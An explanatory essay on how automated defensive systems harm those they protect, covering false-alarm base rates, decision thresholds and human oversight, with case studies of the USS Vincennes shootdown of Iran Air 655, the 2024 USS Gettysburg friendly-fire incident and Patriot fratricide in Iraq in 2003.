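# How automated defensive systems come to harm the people they protect

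## How an automated defence decides, and how it can go wrong

An automated defensive system detects a threat and acts against it, or tells people to act, with little or no human decision in between. Examples include air-defence batteries, antivirus programs and networks of germ detectors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its crew. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, including some that hospitals relied on. In October 2003, air samplers in Houston signalled the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a dangerous infection, though nobody had attacked the city.

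### Detect, classify, decide, act

A missile battery and an air filter have almost nothing in common as engineering, but they work in the same stages. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that automation can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a defensive system, these correspond to detecting, classifying, deciding and acting.

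In a Patriot battery, the radar picks up an object and the computer opens a track, which records the object's number, position, speed and label. The label is based on how the object flies and on IFF (identification friend or foe), radio equipment that signals an aircraft and checks for a coded reply identifying it. The last steps are deciding whether to fire and, if so, launching. Security software monitors what programs do on a computer, compares this with known attacks or the computer's normal behaviour, and may respond with containment, which means cutting off a suspect computer, account or program from the rest of the network. After a disease alarm, people usually handle the labelling and the response. A laboratory test supplies the label, and officials decide whether to close a station or hand out antibiotics.

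Designers can automate each step to a different degree. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores its operator. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, which is known as having a human in the loop. At level six, the operator gets "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", which is known as having a human on the loop. Patriot can work either way. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years.

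US policy draws its main line between these two arrangements. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even when an operator is watching and could override it (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches a human in the loop to the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category and a human on the loop to its "operator-supervised" one. The Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. It exempts supervised systems from an extra round of senior approval when they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles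 against sudden or massed attack, and it does not cover cyberspace capabilities. The White House has since told the Pentagon to review and update the directive.

### Why most alarms can be false

A system can make two kinds of mistake at the classify step. In a false alarm, which statisticians call a false positive, it treats something harmless as a threat. In a missed attack, or false negative, it treats a real threat as harmless or fails to act on it.

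Threats and harmless objects overlap in whatever the sensor measures. Some airliners fly like bombers, and some legitimate programs alter files as malicious ones do. The designer has to put a cutoff somewhere in the overlap. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) explains that, as long as the overlap remains, a decision-maker cannot reduce misses without accepting more false alarms. To reduce both, the defender needs better evidence, such as a second sensor or a working IFF set.

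How many alarms are false also depends on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything the system examines. Suppose 4,000 friendly objects pass for each hostile one, which is about the ratio of allied flights to enemy missiles that the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, gave for Iraq in 2003. Suppose also that the system catches 99% of hostile objects and mislabels 0.1% of friendly ones. Those look like excellent figures. But 0.1% of 4,000 is 4, so the system produces about four wrong hostile labels for each right one, and about 80% of its hostile labels are wrong. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

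share of hostile labels that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d the fraction of hostile objects caught and f the fraction of friendly objects mislabelled. With b at 1 in 4,001 and d at 99%, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| Friendly objects mislabelled | Wrong hostile labels per hostile object | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 98% |
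| 0.1% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 4% |

Raising the catch rate from 99% to a perfect 100% would leave these percentages almost where they are.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made the same calculation for computer networks. He imagined a small installation that each day logs a million records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care when the alarm went off. He had no experiments on network staff, so he relied on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are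 false.

### When acting is worth it

A defence can be worth having even if a high share of its alarms are false. A smoke detector that is usually wrong can still be useful, because checking the kitchen takes little effort and a missed fire can be disastrous. The defender needs a rule that weighs the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed threats.

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that the threat is real. Let C be the loss from acting on a false alarm and M the loss from a missed attack. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, since the loss arises only if the object is harmless. Holding back has an expected loss of p × M. The two are equal when p = C/(C + M), so the defender should act when p is above that threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the rule in a general form for classification software. If the loss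 from a missed attack is nine times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and it makes sense to act against some objects that are probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that turns down a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

In the system above, only about 20% of hostile labels are right, so under the rule a label by itself justifies action only if a miss would do more than about four times as much harm as a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet for sounding a siren but much harder for firing a missile at an object that may be an airliner. C varies from object to object, so any single threshold will be wrong for some of them. M should count only the damage that acting would have prevented, so an interceptor that fails half the time halves M.

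The rule also explains why a system tuned for a massed attack fires too readily in quiet conditions. Few systems recalculate p as conditions change. Most apply fixed criteria, such as speed and angle of descent, that their designers chose for a particular mix of friendly and hostile traffic. Suppose the designers expected one hostile object for each friendly one, and on that assumption a given track has a 90% chance of being hostile, or odds of nine to one. If friendly objects instead outnumber hostile ones by 4,000 to one, the same evidence gives odds of nine to 4,000, a probability of about 0.2%. With a threshold of 10%, the system should now hold fire, but because its criteria are fixed, it fires anyway. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that base rates and the harm assigned to each error are interchangeable, so doubling the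 ratio of hostile to friendly objects has the same effect as doubling the harm of a missed attack. The mistuned system therefore behaves as though a missed attack were 4,000 times as harmful as it really is.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where objects are harder to identify.

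Retuning can correct for a wrong base rate, but it does much less for brittleness, a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not plan for. The calculation above assumes that friendly and hostile objects still look the way they did when the designers set the criteria, and that only their proportions have changed. If a friendly aircraft's IFF set is broken, or electronic interference creates a track where there is no object, the probabilities behind the criteria no longer apply. Hawley found Patriot's algorithms too brittle for use in automatic mode against ordinary aircraft, and ambiguous cases were left to the operators, "if they have the time and expertise".

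### Whether a person can step in

How much time they have is a matter of subtraction. The deadline is the last moment at which the protective action would still work. A human veto counts only if

time from first appearance to deadline − (detection + computation + communication) > time needed to check

Compressed decision time means that a person has too little time between a warning and the deadline for acting on it to verify the warning. In an invented example, a missile comes over the horizon two minutes before impact, and the interceptor must launch at least 30 seconds before impact to be of any use. That leaves 90 seconds. Forming a track takes 20 seconds, computing a label takes 10, and passing the warning to the officer in charge takes 30, so the officer has 30 seconds to decide. If a radio call to the aircraft and a look at the flight schedule take a minute, the officer has time to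 order a launch but not to verify the warning first.

If time runs out before a person decides, a system with a human in the loop does nothing and lets a real attack through, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead and acts even on a false alarm. A designer who expects operators to have little time is in effect choosing which error to risk. Hawley thinks defence against ballistic missiles requires a human on the loop, because an engagement moves too fast for a person to approve each step.

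Checking also takes longer than it looks on paper, because a person needs time to work out what is going on. Hawley and colleagues cite studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly eventless display effectively for more than about half an hour. An American general described the Patriot crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues also cite evidence that people whose task a machine has taken over are slower to notice trouble and to take control.

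Even when people have time to check a machine's output against other available evidence, they may accept it unchecked, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Its example, from outside defence, is the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, because those in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of them were thieves than that the software was wrong. Controlled experiments have also measured the bias. Axelsson worries that staff will instead ignore an alarm that is usually false. Both can be true, because people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right and learn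 to dismiss one that is often wrong, even when an attack is real.

### Four routes to harm

The simplest way these systems cause harm is misidentification, in which the machine, its operators or both label a friendly or harmless object as hostile. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the result was friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The base rate, the threshold and the quality of the evidence all affect the risk of misidentification.

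People can also misread a correct label or reading. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes reported that an approaching airliner was descending, although the ship's own system showed it climbing. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because the error arose somewhere between the screen and the decision, where display design, training and stress affect how people interpret what they see.

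Sometimes the label is right, everyone reads it correctly, and the protective action itself does the harm. Debris from a successful interception can fall on the street below, and isolating an infected server can take a hospital's records offline as well as shut out the intruder. The simple threshold rule counts the harm from a correct action as zero. Ling and Sheng's fuller version subtracts that harm from the harm of a miss, which raises the threshold. If acting would do more harm than the attack, then under this rule the system should never act, however certain the warning.

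The remaining route to harm is one fault repeated across many machines, which requires no enemy and no label. The table above treats errors as scattered, but machines that run the same software can all fail at once. If a hospital has a thousand computers and each independently breaks down one day in a thousand, it loses about one a day and works around it. If they all take the same bad update, the hospital may lose none for years and then all of them in one morning, leaving no spares, even though the average failure rate is the same. The usual precaution is staged release, which means sending a change to a few machines first and to more only if those keep working. In a defensive system, while the first few machines try out a new detection rule, the rest lack its protection against the attack that prompted it.

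## Two Aegis cruisers: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a Navy jet in 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both ships carried versions of the Aegis combat system, which links a long-range radar to computers that track aircraft and guide missiles. In both cases a person decided to fire on an aircraft that had been misidentified.

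Vincennes was protecting itself, another warship and merchant shipping, and the passengers of Flight 655 were bystanders. Their case bears on automated defence because the ship's computers recorded the radar data and many of the crew's button presses, so investigators could compare the system's data with what the crew believed during a few minutes of intense pressure. The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their opinions as the report went up the chain of command.

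### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Aegis automates most of the detecting but little of the classifying. On Vincennes, the computers opened a track for each object the radar picked up, updated its details, including altitude, and sent the object an IFF challenge once a minute. The Link 11 radio network shared tracks between ships so that every crew could refer to an aircraft by the same number.

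The crew could also switch on rules that the computers then applied automatically. One rule in force that morning labelled an unidentified object "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots. Flight 655 stayed below 14,000 feet and flew at less than 400 knots, so people, rather than the computers, labelled it hostile. Operators could not tell an aircraft's size from the radar. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this remained "a matter for human judgment".

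Firing a missile took several people, so there were humans in the loop in the strict sense. The anti-air warfare coordinator had to choose the target and weapon, a missile supervisor had to request a radar beam to guide the missile, and the captain had to turn a key.

The captain and his senior officers worked mainly from four large screens, which showed each track's position, course, speed and label but could not show its altitude changing. Whether an aircraft is climbing or descending is one of the better clues to whether it is attacking. To check, someone had to select the track and read a small block of figures on a console, or ask another person to do it, so the captain usually heard the altitude from someone else.

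### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were threatening merchant ships near the strait. At about 9:15 by the ship's clock, one of the gunboats fired towards a helicopter from Vincennes. Captain Will Rogers took his ship and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery towards the boats at high speed, and Vincennes opened fire at 9:43. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The timeline below is based on the investigation and gives distances in nautical miles.

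| Ship's time | The Airbus, from the ship's recordings | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 miles away, at 900 feet | A tracker labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 9:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew begins radio warnings |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military IFF reply and an F-14 fighter; a gun jams |
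| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports that it intends to fire at 20 miles, and the regional commander agrees but orders a warning first |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 9:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Crew members report a descent; Rogers decides to fire |
| 9:54 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet at impact | Rogers turns the key at 9:54:05; the first missile hits at 9:54:43 |

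The gunfight continued throughout. After one gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information center, the darkened room from which the crew fights the ship. The missile supervisor pressed the button requesting a guidance beam more than 20 times to no effect, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed his own steps. The coordinator, who had learned the post on the job, kept pressing "engage" while his console displayed a prompt to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key.

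About seven minutes passed between detection and the order to fire. Roughly half that time had gone before Rogers, who had the authority to fire, first heard of a possible threat, about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. He had to decide before the aircraft came within about ten miles, because his missiles were less likely to work at closer range. Iranian aircraft could launch Maverick missiles from up to 13 miles. Crowe pointed out that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew more time, but a ship close to an airfield loses that advantage.

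The crew had few ways to verify the threat before the deadline. American ships in the Gulf each had a single civilian-band VHF radio, set to the international distress frequency. Changing the preset frequencies could take more than an hour, so nobody could quickly ask air traffic control about the flight. According to Cox's *The Fog of War* (2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's historical office, the Americans broadcast seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the civilian one. The warnings gave a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they meant. The pilot was busy climbing and talking to controllers, and probably was not listening to the distress channel.

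A warship's challenge could itself endanger an airliner. The investigators recorded that on 8 June, less than a month earlier, a British Airways flight near Dubai had followed an American warship's instruction to turn and almost collided with another airliner.

### How an airliner got a fighter's label

Standing orders told ships to mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The tracker followed these orders in giving the Airbus its first hostile label as it crossed the coast. Crowe argued that the later identification as an F-14 made little difference, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft the same way. If he was right, the blanket order mattered more than any operator's error.

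The order also did not account for the base rate of civilian flights. Airlines had scheduled ten flights out of Bandar Abbas that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from the airport over the previous eight days. The Iranians also flew other fighters from there, and a fighter was more likely during a battle than on a quiet morning. Eleven F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas during fighting with the US Navy in April. Still, an aircraft leaving the airport had a good chance of being an airliner, and the label meant treating it as an enemy until someone could show otherwise.

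The F-14 identification probably came from an IFF reply attributed to the wrong aircraft. Mode II of IFF is military, while civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III. The Airbus sent only a Mode III code, 6760, throughout its flight. To question an aircraft by hand, the identification supervisor on Vincennes selected it on his screen, which opened a listening window at that distance from the ship. The window did not follow the aircraft, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the Airbus flew towards the ship. The weather that morning was bending radio signals along the surface of the sea, so a reply from a military aircraft parked at the airport could have reached the ship. The supervisor saw Mode II code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14.

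The Mode II reply appeared only once, and the main Aegis computers never recorded one from the Airbus. The crew still treated that stray signal as strong evidence against the aircraft. The Airbus also sent a steady stream of correct civilian Mode III replies, but Iranian military aircraft used Mode III too, so the crew saw nothing in those replies to rule out a fighter and gave them almost no weight.

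On 28 June the regional command had sent ships a list of commercial flights for the first time. It showed Flight 655 every Tuesday and Sunday, and 3 July was a Sunday. The identification supervisor checked the list when the track appeared but found no match. Cox attributes the mistake to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The Airbus left 27 minutes late, and Iranian clocks were half an hour ahead of the ship's, so the supervisor had to convert the time and then allow for a delay. At 9:51 one officer stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the crew continued to treat the track as an F-14.

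### Climbing or descending

According to the investigators, reports of the aircraft's altitude were correct until about 9:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed track data over the ship's internal voice circuit, began reporting that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, eventually shouting. Three other crew members supported his account, though perhaps not independently. His own console showed that the Airbus was climbing the whole time.

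Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who attributed the error to stress. They thought the coordinator, having accepted that the aircraft was an F-14, may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out distances that others took for heights, or confused the two figures himself. Distance falls steadily as an aircraft approaches, so anyone who mistook it for height would have thought the aircraft was descending. One crew member later added to the confusion by recalling a height of 7,800 feet, which the Airbus passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

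Rogers himself blamed the track number. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, gives his account, based on an interview with him. Vincennes had assigned the Airbus track number 4474, and the nearby frigate USS Sides had assigned it 4131. The Aegis computers matched both numbers to one aircraft and kept 4131, without alerting the operators. Another American ship had given the number 4474 to a US Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away, and the British destroyer HMS Manchester passed that track into the shared network. As the Airbus approached a range of 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Someone typed in the number, got the A-6's data, and reported a fast, descending aircraft.

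Cox tells this version as fact, but Fogarty had concluded that no such mix-up occurred. He reasoned that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time, but the claim is about 4474. Fogarty's own timeline also shows that a console operator on Vincennes called up the second 4474 for five seconds at 9:52. Dotterway plotted the recorded heights against distance and found an almost perfectly straight climb once she removed that one entry, which confirms that it belonged to a different aircraft. Her plot does not establish that anyone passed the A-6's figures to Rogers, and the evidence for that is mainly his own recollection.

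The timing also suggests that the track number mix-up doesn't fully explain the false reports. The second 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, so it was gone before 9:54, but the false reports continued until the ship launched its missiles. The mix-up could still have first led the crew to think the aircraft was descending. Some of them remembered hearing about a descent when the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away, around the time of the look-up.

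Whatever its source, the error passed through Rogers's chief adviser on air defence, who could have caught it. He had the correct height on the console in front of him and did not look. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because he trusted familiar colleagues over an accurate machine. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's information alone. Crist thought the adviser's last report may have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since even a climbing aircraft at that distance could have attacked.

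### The captain who kept silent

About 18 miles from Vincennes, Commander David Carlson of USS Sides was watching the same aircraft and concluded it was no threat. Its course would take it clear of his ship, he knew of little an F-14 could do against a ship, and he had detected none of the radar signals a fighter might give off. According to Cox, he had also pointed his missile-guidance radar at it, which sets off a warning in a fighter's cockpit and usually provokes a reaction. The aircraft kept climbing steadily, as an airliner would. Two of his crew had separately identified it as a "Haj" flight, the sailors' name for a regular airliner on that route. They said they told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it.

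Carlson did not pass his judgement on to Vincennes because he assumed that the newer ship's Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than he had. He was probably right about the radar, but he could not see from his own ship that people on the cruiser were no longer reading its data correctly. An independent opinion would have been most valuable at that point, but the cruiser's reputation discouraged him from offering one.

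### The finding of prudence and its critics

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he had and used, the short time available and his belief that his ships were in danger. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come well inside that distance, which Fogarty took as a sign that Rogers understood what was at stake. Fogarty found no negligence by anyone in the Navy and said that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran and argued that a captain in combat cannot check every report and has to rely on his team.

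Some Navy officers, including captains of nearby ships who had recognised the airliner, thought that Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency. Cox writes that earlier that morning Rogers had moved his ship 50 miles from its assigned station before a superior ordered him back, and that he later entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, against standing orders. The admiral who gave him permission to fire on the boats did not know where Rogers was. Crowe told the press that Vincennes had been in international waters, and later admitted that this was wrong. Film shot aboard shows the crew cheering and shouting. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his tour of duty.

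The two sides were partly answering different questions. Fogarty's finding concerns what a captain should do once his officers have told him that a fighter is diving at his ship. It bears less on whether Rogers should have been fighting gunboats at close range under a civilian air route. That battle came first in Crowe's own list of the problems Rogers faced, and Rogers had his screen set to the boats for most of the critical minutes.

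### Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg endangered aircraft it was supposed to protect. It was the air-defence commander for the strike group around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea. It was also the first ship of its class to complete an extensive modernisation that upgraded its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation a year later. The fullest accounts of the investigation are TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

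The trouble began well before the launch. In the previous 45 days Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven, and it had rejoined three days earlier. It took no part in planning that night's air strikes on Yemen, and the carrier's air wing did not send its air-defence plan to every unit involved. Air Force Times gives the sequence in Greenwich time, in which the date was still 21 December:

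- **About 5 p.m.:** The strike group launched its attack.
- **About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m.:** Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities, went down.
- **Later that evening:** The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders switched strike jets to hunting drones and missiles. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it.
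- **As the jets returned:** Some radio messages went unacknowledged. The cruiser's crew came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed, and two jets still in the air carried the label "unknown".
- **11:25 to 11:26 p.m.:** Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets, which its crew had taken for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The two men in the first jet watched the missile curve towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew considered ejecting too but waited a moment, and the missile fired at them passed one or two plane lengths behind. Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The threat Gettysburg's crew feared was real. American forces had shot down several drones and a cruise missile earlier that night, according to a Central Command statement carried by Fortune (2024).

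Someone broadcast "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A military lawyer was the first on the strike group's staff to notice the problem, after seeing friendly symbols where the display had previously shown a cruise missile. The battle watch captain, who supervised the fight for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. TWZ also reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to stop, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the jets conflicting information.

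### When a missing reply looks like an enemy

Gettysburg's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently for weeks. It sometimes displayed old data or did not show replies in Mode 5, the encrypted military mode that only friendly aircraft can answer. Link 16 had also been dropping out. The crew had not properly reported these faults up the chain of command, and TWZ reports that the people on watch did not know IFF was not working. The crew had also narrowed the ship's radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and restored it only shortly before the launches. The radar plane overhead was having radar problems too.

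Because of the fault, a missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of a missile than the crew knew. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the air for every incoming missile, that missiles never answer an IFF challenge, and that 99% of friendly aircraft do. The odds that a silent object is a missile are then ten to one in favour, a probability of about 91%. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the odds fall to about five to one against, or about 17%. These figures are invented, but any similar set would show the same effect. The screen looks the same with or without the fault, so only someone who knows about the fault can tell how little a missing reply means.

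The same weakness affected a built-in safeguard. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explained in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that Aegis automatically challenges a target before launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. If a friendly reply never reaches the computer, the check does not block the shot. Eyer also wrote that the ship's software came with known faults that nobody had told the crew about, and that these delayed IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators.

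According to Eyer, some people aboard had identified the jet correctly. One operator received a friendly reply before the helicopter landing, but when the radar found the aircraft again, someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the system. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote months before the Navy released its findings. The published investigation supports his account of the IFF and Link 16 failures, and a senior officer told TWZ that the IFF fault affected ships across the fleet. There is less evidence for the accounts of individual operators.

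The main computers on Vincennes held the right data, but people misread or ignored it. On Gettysburg the display was wrong, and nothing on the screen showed the crew that it was. The cases overlap somewhat, because a misleading IFF readout started the error in 1988, and the investigators of the 2024 shootdown thought that enough correct information existed elsewhere to have prevented the launch. More trust in the screen might have saved the Airbus, but the Super Hornet's crew needed someone on the cruiser to doubt the screen, and the watch had not been told of any reason to.

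This time the investigation criticized the captain's decision to fire as "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose; TWZ quotes the first adjective as "responsible". The investigation also found that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Hodges left his command about a month afterwards. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group from poor equipment and limited proficiency. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called the incident preventable despite the pressure of combat.

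The two verdicts differ partly because the inquiries applied different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information he had used, whereas the later investigators judged Hodges by the "totality of information available" to him. Rogers would have fared worse under the second standard, because a console beside him showed the correct height.

### What the Navy changed

Many of Fogarty's recommendations addressed what had gone wrong on Vincennes. He asked the Navy to consider displaying altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the IFF window follow the aircraft an operator had selected. He recommended that crews practise in crowded airspace, for example by having some target drones imitate airliners during live missile exercises. He also wanted new civilian air routes over the Gulf and, until those were in place, wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing.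 Crist promised to correct the order that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. Crowe called for a broader redesign of the displays so that a captain could find the crucial facts without looking back and forth between screens. The Secretary of Defense approved the report, with these changes, for action.

Fogarty also recommended research into how combat stress affects crews on ships with complex command systems. Crist wanted the Navy's battle simulations to include measures of human performance under overload. In 1992, Dotterway wrote that recent studies of the incident had focused on stress and decision-making. She thought this emphasis was mistaken and feared that the Navy would work on an "apparent" problem instead of the real one. Training and calmer displays should help if stress caused the false reports of a descent. But if operators looked up the wrong aircraft, the system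 needs to alert them when a track number changes, and none of Fogarty's published recommendations for Aegis covered that.

The Navy's explanation of the 2024 shootdown also differs between sources. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the causes as too little training together, a lack of cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up to stop a mistake. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults. Yet officials told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and had started 15 initiatives through the organisation that trains crews for surface combat. Work on the IFF software was still under way when they spoke in December 2025.

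Neither set of remedies came with published evidence that it reduced mistakes. Fogarty did not specify an error rate to reduce in his recommendations, and the officials in 2025 described spending and new programmes. Shootdowns are so rare that years could pass without one by luck, so counting them would not show whether the remedies worked. The Navy could get better evidence by simulating both incidents for crews with and without the new displays and training, and counting how many fire. It could test the IFF repair more simply, by measuring the share of friendly replies that reach the operator's screen before and after the new software is installed. TWZ's account of the briefing includes no such figure.

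## Patriot missiles and allied aircraft in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. Patriot's computer classified approaching aircraft as hostile itself, whereas people had made that decision on the Aegis cruisers. In automatic mode, the computer could also fire.

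### An automatic mode borrowed from nuclear defence

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where two soldiers sit at screens. Usually six batteries report to a battalion command post. Hawley regards Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each shot, as only a small advance on Hawk, the missile system it followed. Automatic mode was a much bigger change, because operators could do little except switch it on or stop an engagement. It had few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where a person could influence what the computer did next.

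The automatic logic suited Safeguard, the nuclear defence system it came from. Friendly jets don't fly at the edge of space, and a missed nuclear warhead would have been catastrophic, so it made sense to let the computer run the battle once someone had given the go-ahead. Patriot's automatic mode used the same logic, but when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews in official guidance not to use that mode. The Army had included it because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies. From 1988, upgrades gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to defend against Iraq's Scud missiles.

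The Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War with more confidence in Patriot than the evidence supported. It first said that Patriots had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds they targeted, and later cut the number to 24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. A congressional study concluded that the best evidence supported between zero and four successes. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Patriot project manager's documents did not support his claim of 70% success. One of the first celebrated interceptions, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia on 18 January 1991, was a false alarm. A wartime Army document recorded a Scud kill, but a Pentagon history, GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, attributes the Patriot launches to false targets.

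Hawley also heard of near misses during the war between friendly aircraft and Patriots in automatic mode. He writes that the Army still went on to rely on that mode while giving crews less training and staffing them with less experienced soldiers.

### The Tornado

Patriot crews saw signs of trouble before the invasion began. Riggs (2004), a television reporter attached to a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, wrote in *Blue On Blue* that radar screens showed missiles that did not exist and sometimes labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre yelling "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs that they had almost shot down a Navy jet. A Patriot battery in Jordan had already seen false tracks, but an internal Army report later found that nobody had warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

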